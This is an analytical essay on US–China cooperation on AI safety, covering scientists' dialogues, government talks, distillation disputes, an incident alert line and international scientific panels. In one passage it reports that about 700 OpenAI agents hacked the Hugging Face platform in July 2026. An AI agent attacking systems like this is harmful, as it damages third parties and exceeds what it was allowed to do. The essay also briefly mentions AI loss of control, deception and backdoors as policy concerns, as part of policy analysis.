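Other differences between the two languages are easier to point to. In this table the Chinese wording appears in literal translation.

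| Statement | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI safety is "a global public good" | a global common interest |
| Ditchley | developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that a system is within the red lines | developers must prove it in order to get the regulator's approval |
| London | states should "commit to prevention efforts" | states should commit to joint efforts at prevention |
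| London | "domestic capacity" to test AI systems | autonomous or self-reliant capacity |
| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake | hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
| London | non-state actors include criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" | non-state actors are those without government authorization |

The last difference could matter a great deal if, for example, a private company broke into foreign hospital networks under contract to its country's security ministry. Under the English definition, the company looks like a non-state actor that both states should help to stop, but under the Chinese definition the statement does not cover it, because a government authorized its actions.

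The two sides' definitions probably differ because the translation was rushed, not because they negotiated different terms. The figures for money and lives differ by a factor of ten in opposite directions, which neither side could have wanted. But an accidental difference can hide a disagreement as well as a deliberate one can. The seismologists of 1959 discovered a mismatch of this kind only after they had begun to argue, and no one has yet had to apply the London definitions to a real case.

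### Is AI safety a global public good?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and nobody can keep others from benefiting. A stable climate is a standard example. The Ditchley signatories had already applied the term to AI safety, and in Venice they put it in the title of their statement.

The argument for the label is that countries will spend too little on safety research without an agreement. Suppose two countries can each pay 6 for research, and the results of either country's work are worth 4 to each of them. A country that acts alone pays 6 for a benefit of 4, so it won't fund the research. If both act, each pays 6 and receives 8, so both gain from an agreement to act together.

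This works less well if the same research also makes AI systems more powerful. Suppose one country is ahead and sharing its results helps the other catch up, which the leader counts as a loss of 3. The leader now puts in 6, receives 8 and loses 3, so it ends up worse off than if it had done nothing, although its rival gains. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, a method that shows how a model reaches its answers can help a developer find dangerous behavior and also build a better model. Blomquist and colleagues think work such as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans is easier to separate. That area is narrower than the one the Venice signatories wanted to carve out.

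Blomquist and colleagues also raise objections about power. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may be less accountable for it. Developing countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their growth, as many saw limits on emissions. Some governments resist the idea of global public goods because they fear losing sovereignty. Postcolonial critics of climate policy have argued that the term can impose equal duties on countries that did not contribute equally to the problem. Agarwal and Narain made a similar objection about the oceans and forests.

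The phrase also means different things to different groups. In Blomquist and colleagues' comparison, the Venice signatories meant mainly technical measures, such as safety protocols and verification methods. A report by Chinese scholars applied it to the ability to govern AI and stressed balanced development. A United Nations advisory body included institutions and infrastructure for development. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued two months before the Venice meeting, calls for technology transfer and "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" without using the phrase. A government with few advanced chips could endorse the Venice title and then request more chips.

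Three of the paper's authors, Robert Trager, Brian Tse and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, signed the Shanghai statement, and Trager had also signed in Beijing and Venice. Not every author endorses every point, but people in the dialogues clearly know these objections. It is therefore hard to argue that technical language has hidden the politics from the scientists. Officials who read only the statements are more likely to miss the politics.

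### Did the scientists settle anything?

There is good evidence that the agreement is sincere. All four founders signed at Ditchley in 2023 and again in London in 2026, during intense rivalry between their countries. Bengio called the Beijing meeting "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring Chinese and Western experts together. The texts also became more specific, at least about procedures, which would be surprising if the signatories could agree only on generalities.

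Some of the proposals would burden one side more than the other. In London, the signatories said delayed release was especially suitable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot take them back. Many Chinese companies publish their models this way, while the leading American companies keep their best models private, so the Chinese signatories accepted a rule that would probably hurt Chinese companies more. The Beijing audit would have intruded on both governments. The scientists therefore did agree to proposals that would burden their own side, which some critics overlook, although signing them placed no burden on either state.

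It is much harder to find a disagreement that the dialogues ended. Many participants seem to have agreed before they arrived. In the same month as the Ditchley meeting, Bengio and others published a policy paper that, according to TIME, also asked companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safe and ethical use. The University of Oxford (2024) announced a similar appeal from 25 experts, including Hinton, Yao and Dawn Song, another IDAIS signatory. At Geneva in 1958 the Soviets gave up their claim about acoustic detection after seeing the data, and at least one senior Soviet scientist seems to have changed his mind about missile defense in 1964. The published accounts of IDAIS describe no comparable change of position. Someone may have changed their mind in a private session, but the joint statements would not show it.

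The organizers also chose participants who cared about extreme risks, and the participants discussed dangers that threaten both states: systems that escape control, terrorists and criminals. Governments often have other priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, from the American research institution Brookings, reports that consultations for a 2026 UN meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Scientists who meet to discuss safety therefore leave out what many governments care about most.

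China's official texts cover subjects that the dialogues leave out. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes using AI to interfere in other states' affairs, and urges major powers in particular to be prudent about military AI. In a spring 2026 initiative reported by China Daily, Chinese scientific associations called for respect for different social systems and development paths. The London statement, which Chinese scientists signed at about the same time as the 2026 initiative, includes none of these points.

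The omission of military AI is less suspicious than it looks, because other experts discuss it elsewhere. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman describes seven years in a separate American and Chinese track II dialogue on AI and national security. The two countries' experts have divided the work, so a scientist who discusses AI deception in Shanghai is not denying that AI has military uses. The omission of chip controls is harder to excuse in this way, because the proposals for verification, market access and shared benefits all depend partly on who can get advanced chips.

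### Influence on governments

The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai. The organizers' accounts of the first four dialogues describe no similar session with serving American officials. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, although a citation does not mean that any government adopted a proposal.

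Zhang made the strongest claim, saying at Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a credible reference when writing policies and regulations. He was in a position to know about China, but he co-founded the series, and the organizers' release names no resulting policy.

Later official language often resembles the scientists' texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, has collected examples. Its July 2026 update quotes President Xi Jinping on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". However, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He spoke three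 months before the scientists first met at Ditchley, so Chinese diplomats did not learn the idea from IDAIS. The dialogues may have reinforced it, or given officials who already held it foreign scientists to cite.

The timing of the Shanghai meeting is poor evidence that it influenced Chinese AI commitments. The meeting ended on 25 July 2025, and the next day CAICT and other Chinese institutions released their commitments framework, which had new sections on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI. Two CAICT staff members had just signed the IDAIS statement. But the framework built on commitments from December 2024, and the institutions can hardly have written the new sections overnight. CAICT's staff may instead have brought ideas from their own work to the dialogue. Earlier dialogues could also have shaped the framework, but there is no published record of that.

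Three months after London, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai warned that frontier AI posed potential threats to critical infrastructure. The American and Chinese governments already knew of the threat by then. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, but nothing on the public record connects the two proposals.

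## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The shared-norms claim holds that scientists agree where diplomats cannot, so it depends partly on how much the diplomats agree. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved very little. They resumed talks in 2026. By November the two presidents had agreed on an alert line for AI incidents and, by the American account, on keeping humans involved in military decisions. They still disagreed about chips and about whether Chinese companies were stealing from American ones.

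### Two delegations with different agendas

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2026) writes that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its controls on chip exports. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also describes a mismatch, but says that the meeting was about military uses of AI and drifted into politics and trade. Ryan Hass, a former American official, called the talks "shambolic" in a Brookings interview because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. American analysts still disagree about the subject of the meeting, which somewhat supports his view. All three accounts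 are American, and a Chinese delegate might describe the talks differently.

The technical agenda in Geneva, though it sounded neutral, suited Washington better than Beijing. US export controls were already in force, and a meeting confined to extreme risks would have left them in place. China wanted them changed, so it had more reason to send people who could argue about policy. At the 1958 Geneva conference, American scientists similarly faced a Soviet panel that included a senior diplomat.

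Both governments say they want to keep politics out of the talks, but they seem to mean opposite things by this. Washington sees a Chinese delegate who brings up chips as politicizing a discussion of safety. Xiao, who reports Beijing's preference for technical talks, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which implies that the restrictions themselves politicize it. An agreement to hold "technical" talks can therefore hide a disagreement about whether chips belong in them.

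The Geneva talks may have led to a later agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organization, credits the talks with this agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce a policy that each side already favored.

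### The return to talks

MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the return to talks to one American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Instead, it let selected organizations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, use Mythos to repair their own systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The scientists' London statement, issued less than two weeks after the announcement, left open whether a rival country's companies should have such access.

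President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to start an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Concordia AI noted that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the scope, although China's ambassador in Washington had called for a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. In early September, Xiao was still urging both governments to hurry. She observed that Beijing had not published an agenda, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed items.

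In the meantime both sides made the dialogue harder. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, though it later lifted the order for the less capable one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose quality shocked Silicon Valley. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned internal use of Claude.

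### Distillation

Much of the anger over Kimi K3 concerned distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model can acquire much of the first one's skill at far lower cost. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing products. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew about them. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok reported. Its Ministry of Commerce had already said the sanctions Bessent raised reflected double standards,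 according to Xiao.

Distillation can be a standard technique and still be used wrongfully, just as photocopying is an ordinary way to infringe a copyright. Engineers can help settle factual questions, such as whether a cluster of accounts sent a model millions of systematic questions, but not who ought to own the answers. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips have more to gain from a method that saves computing power, so a rule against distillation would affect China's development rights as well as American property.

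The question of how much distillation has helped China is more technical. Researchers could investigate it by training two similar models, one with the distilled answers and one without. But the Chinese companies have the data, and publishing it could amount to admitting that they used distillation.

Both governments could easily sign a promise to prevent "model theft". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, lists model theft among the subjects on which the two governments could define red lines. An American official would probably take the phrase to cover distillation, while a Chinese official could take it to mean only breaking into a company's computers and copying the model itself, which both countries already oppose.

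The two governments made a similar promise in 2015, when they agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI governance, describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

### The alert line

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. MacCarthy and Schonander had worried about a rumor that Beijing would send a senior party leader, which would give the first meeting a political tone. In the event, Bessent and He were also in charge of the trade talks, so each knew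 what the other wanted on tariffs and technology, even if the written agenda on AI left out commerce.

Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

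The governments used different names for what they had set up. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the Chinese government wrote "AI" wherever the White House wrote "SI". The state news agency Xinhua also used "artificial intelligence" in its report, *Urgent* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, since Trump uses the new term for all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read "SI incidents" that way might decide that an accident with an ordinary model did not count.

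A more serious gap is that nobody has said publicly what would trigger an alert, as Berkowitz pointed out in September. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The officials may have settled these points in private, but if they have not, the two governments have agreed on wording without agreeing on how the channel would work.

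In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. The case shows why the details of the alert system matter, because Washington might not have classed the hack as a threat to national security and would have had to learn the facts from OpenAI. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the system.

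If the agents had entered a Chinese bank, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. Xiao's main argument for better communication is that a government could mistake one for the other. Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, thinks an alert line requires only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities, not trust. That seems right for setting up the line, but using it requires a little more, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call to say it was an accident.

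Earlier attempts at contact between the two countries failed for simpler reasons, even though both governments had working telephones. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, when the US defense secretary tried to call about a Chinese balloon over the United States, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

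### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also wanted "no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The restrictions came just before the presidents were to meet, the timing Xiao had asked governments to avoid. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations.

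The presidents met anyway, on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions. His remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), include at least two versions of the commitment, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming drone would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither version specifies whether the human must choose the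 target or may just approve a machine's choice.

Bessent did not mention any exchange of testing methods in the remarks that AsiaOne reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

These results suggest that scientists and diplomats differ less than the shared-norms claim implies. The governments have agreed to alert each other to incidents and say they will compare tests, both close to what the scientists in Venice recommended. The presidents also dealt with military AI, which the scientists' statements largely avoid. They did not resolve the dispute over chip controls, but the scientists had not tried to. Part of the scientists' apparent advantage may therefore come from their choice of subjects. The scientists were still quicker and more thorough. In 2024 they had already described what a developer should do when a model passes a warning threshold, while two years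 later the governments had not published a threshold for alerting each other to an incident.

### What to leave off the agenda

Xiao considers the main obstacles to be "less technical than political". She argues that experts already discuss many of the technical issues in unofficial meetings, including the scientists' dialogues, so a shortage of ideas cannot explain the lack of official progress. She wants governments to restrain their sanctions and rhetoric, protect contacts between researchers, and set up a joint technical working group on failures of advanced AI. She does not ask Washington to give up export controls in return. She suggests systemic risks, such as AI's effects on children, jobs and education, as the least politically sensitive subject. The two governments may find these easier to discuss because neither blames the other for them, although they are also politically contested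 within each country.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrower agenda. They want regular exchanges between technical experts in government agencies, with senior officials present, about a short list of dangers that the experts can treat as technical problems. These include cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls, limits on open-source models, and China's access to American models. They also reject bargaining and do not want the talks to aim at shared norms. Each side would describe its best practices, and neither would adopt a measure only because the other had.

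This proposal openly sets the disagreements aside, and it is more balanced than it first appears. It protects an American policy by leaving out export controls and a Chinese one by leaving out open-source models, since Chinese companies publish most of their models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Excluding model access is harder on China, because hospitals and banks there also need to fix the flaws that a new American model could find.

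Excluding bargains also limits what the talks can achieve. If each side does only what it would have done alone, the talks can correct ignorance but cannot solve problems in which restraint is worthwhile only when the rival is restrained too. Suppose both governments would like companies to delay a risky release by three months, but each fears that the other's companies would use the time to catch up. Comparing best practices would not help them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that place some limits on development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. But he too would keep chip controls out of any bargain, and he would tighten them at the same time.

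Singer rejects a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He does not argue the point at length, but a likely reason is that a safety promise is difficult to check, and chips already delivered would keep working if China broke it. The deal may also interest Beijing less than it once did. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a license, because China was building its own supply. He had an obvious interest in making the controls seem painless, but China's reluctance to buy would fit a policy of self-reliance.

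Singer's optimism is based on testing. Since 2024 the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. This is the sort of agreement to expect if the shared-norms claim is true, and the people who reached it had strong commercial and national reasons to differ. But the agreement came from comparing published work, so it does not show that the researchers needed a dialogue to reach it.

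Chinese experts also want narrow talks, but they sometimes set different limits. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by Concordia AI, would limit the discussion to high-risk issues, but she adds that "AI security" should not become an excuse for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. For her, a narrow agenda is partly a way to stop the United States from applying the security label more widely. She also says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone. An American who proposed sharing "best practices" might not realize that this was the kind of thing she meant.

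### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, including the two years when official talks stopped. Xiao takes part in it. The American participants Hass and R. David Edelman attribute its survival to mutual interest and say the governments do not trust each other on these issues. Both sides fear that AI could draw their countries into a war neither intended.

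Edelman, who has worked in government, says track II meetings also offer governments "total deniability". Officials can watch an idea develop and disown it if it becomes embarrassing. They also lack time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of each problem. Hass describes progress as jagged, since some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a good deal. An organizer who judged the dialogue by one session could easily have ended it too early.

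This history is evidence against the advice to keep military matters out of an AI dialogue. The participants chose national security as their subject, and it gave them a reason to continue when relations were bad. More of them were former officials and policy experts than laboratory scientists, so a shared scientific method cannot be the main reason the talks continued. But Hass and Edelman were describing their own work, and in the interview they did not identify a government decision that resulted from it, so their account is better evidence of why people kept meeting than of whether the talks influenced governments.

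People in such dialogues may also be more hopeful than the officials they want to influence. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial (track II) dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll can only suggest a pattern, because it had just thirteen respondents, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals. The officials had also watched many talks collapse for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as a politician's visit to Taiwan, and their ratings may reflect that risk rather than the topics themselves.

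### Topics on which the documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and marked 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic and discussed where their grades differed. They graded the overlap "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there were important differences, and "weak" if the two countries mostly understood the topic differently or emphasized different things.

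They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how systems work. Overlap was also strong on two approaches, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of groups. They found only moderate overlap on most of the subjects that come up in talks about extreme risks, including dangerous capabilities, testing, audits and registration. The details show that the same term can cover different meanings.

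| Term | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developers report models trained with more than a set amount of computing | Providers file algorithms that could mobilize the public |
| Outside audits | A desirable independent check | An option for companies that cannot do the testing themselves |
| Tests involving dangerous chemicals | Does AI make a weapon easier to build than the internet alone does? | Does the system produce prohibited content? |

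A small chatbot with a large audience might have to register only under the Chinese rule, while a huge model that a company uses only in its lab might have to register only under the American one. If the scientists at Ditchley had asked officials from both countries about registration, both sides could have said that a system already existed or was on its way, while meaning quite different kinds of system.

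The method has weaknesses that Siddiqui and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They did not calculate how consistently different readers would code the same passage. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump has since rescinded the most important of those documents, a Biden order on AI. Governments that use similar wording in domestic documents also might not accept the same international rule.

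The choice of which results to discuss matters more here. Siddiqui and colleagues analyzed only the topics with strong or moderate overlap, to identify promising subjects. One topic they graded weak was "input controls", defined as conditions on the sale or use of data and computing power, which would include the chip controls. They mention those controls in their introduction, so they have not hidden the dispute. But a diplomat who used their recommendations as an agenda would omit the main dispute.

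### What a state risks by cooperating

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four risks that a suspicious government might see in joint safety research. The research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival more than the government's own country, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned through each risk for four areas of research, but did not collect new data or estimate the benefits of cooperation.

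| Area | Example | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data center's security, or a rival builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments shape the standard to favor themselves |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to build more powerful or harmful systems |
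| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | Testers reveal sensitive knowledge, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification can be fairly safe because it only confirms a claim that someone has already made. They compared it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using certified cameras and other sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols mainly consist of what both sides already know. Evaluations are more delicate because a good tester tries to draw out a model's full abilities, and the techniques for doing this are as useful to developers as to testers. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks.

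Singer co-wrote the paper, yet in 2026 he wanted official talks to begin with testing. The two positions are compatible if governments discuss how to organize tests but keep the most revealing methods to themselves, as he recommends. Each government can then check less of what the other reports. If the Americans report that a model is safe but will not explain how they tested it, the Chinese have to trust the result or test the model themselves.

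Subjects ranked low in technical risk can still be political. Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols could become more politicized than the other areas, because states and companies use international standards to advance their own interests. Defining an "AI incident", for example, exposes no secrets, but it determines when a government must contact the other and which country's companies must explain what happened.

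All four risks concern what a state might give away or suffer through joint research, and the second matters most to the country that is ahead. A country that is behind also worries, as Cai did, that it will end up following rules its rival wrote. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and adding Cai's objection would make protocols look considerably less safe to Beijing than to Washington.

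## Scientific reports and panels on AI: agreement by limiting scope

Governments that disagree about what to do about AI can still ask scientists what is known about it. The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, and a scientific panel at the United Nations now try to answer that question. Each has a scope rule that leaves policy to others.

The three bodies overlap a good deal. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first, helps steer the second and co-chairs the third. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, who founded the IDAIS meetings with Bengio, advised the first and help steer the second. Agreement among the three bodies about a risk is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

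### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

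These advisers "provided technical feedback only", and the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so no government could remove a passage, as governments did with the 2014 climate summary, but no government had to accept the text either. According to a disclaimer, the report may not represent the views of the governments that supported it, any individual writer, or even Bengio. Bengio and colleagues describe their review process in some detail but mention no way for an adviser to publish a dissent.

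The new edition avoids some disputes by leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems. Bengio gives two sensible reasons for the narrower scope: careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and the UN panel would deal with wider concerns. But an official who took the table of contents as a definition of AI safety would include biological weapons and loss of control and leave out biased hiring software and the water that data centers use.

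The report describes an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Opponents and supporters of regulation could each quote the part that suits them. The report leaves the disagreement unresolved but doesn't hide it, because anyone who reads the whole passage can see that a choice remains.

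In the forewords, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, writes about trust, adoption and prosperity, while Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, writes that for the Global South safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and calls for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data. Vaishnaw also says the report reviews the "concentration of power", but the table of contents lists no section on it, though it does list sections on labor markets and human autonomy. Bengio seems to share the concern. He told the news site Transformer that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to build monopolies, or politicians to hold on to power.

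### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought AI safety researchers together in April 2025 and again on 18–19 May 2026. The second report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), describes itself as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all writing as individuals.

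Staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, who were missing from the first four IDAIS lists, contributed in Singapore, as did people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The narrower subject probably made it easier for them to take part, since a company can endorse a research topic without promising to change a product.

Research topics are also easier to agree on than rules because scientists can add topics to a list. Two scientists who would compete for the same grant can both sign a list that includes their fields. The 2025 edition covered how to assess risks, how to build safer systems, and how to control them once they are in use. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, how society can withstand failures and misuse. The executive summary reports "a high level of expert agreement" and describes no dispute among the contributors.

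Casper and Mindermann write that sharing many of the findings of safety research often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". They make a similar claim in the summary and cite Bucknall and colleagues, who were more cautious, especially about evaluations, which come first in the Singapore research agenda. The summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but a government may worry more about helping its rival catch up.

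The most contested subject is open-weight models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. They recognize the benefits for research and customization, but write that users can remove the safeguards and that such models are implicated in many incidents of misuse. Their priorities include retraining a model for harm before its release, to see how dangerous it could become, and finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge permanently.

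Suppose American and Chinese researchers both run such a test, and the dangerous knowledge returns every time. Someone must then decide whether the company may publish the model. Managing misuse may well be a "shared international interest", as the consensus says, but a ban on publication would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, as would the delays that the IDAIS scientists proposed in London.

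The contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". For child sexual abuse images, they consider the science fairly mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacles. The scope rule lets them say that stronger policies are needed, but they do not propose any particular law. This leaves open the part of the problem on which governments and companies are most likely to disagree.

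### The United Nations panel

States themselves set the UN panel's scope. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limits the panel to non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, with at most two from any country, and one of its two chairs must come from a developing country. The chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

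The states bargained over the wording. A June 2025 negotiating draft (United Nations, 2025) used the phrase "scientific assessments" and did not mention geography in the clause that created the panel. The next draft changed the phrase to "evidence-based scientific assessments" and added "balanced geographic representation". The geographic wording matters more because it affects who decides what deserves assessment.

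The panel's first, preliminary report came out in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes it as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The text shows some disagreements. On AI and elections, the members write that some experts see interference in recent cases and others dispute this. On jobs, they cite a 15 percent relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, as well as Danish data that show almost no effect. They suggest that institutions explain the difference. They do not say which members held which view.

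Their treatment of open models is less tidy. One passage attributes a "sovereignty advantage" to open-weight models, since sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot cut off access. It then warns that users can remove the safeguards and that the producer cannot see or stop misuse. A separate box calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" and praises its transparency before discussing the difficulty of control.

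A table in the same report distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers publish only the finished model's weights, from open-source ones, whose developers also publish some of what went into making them, such as training data. But the box includes open-weight models in its history of open-source AI. Outsiders can inspect far less when only the weights are public, so a government could use the praise for transparency to defend models that are much less transparent. The inconsistency may have arisen because the members wrote the table and the box separately.

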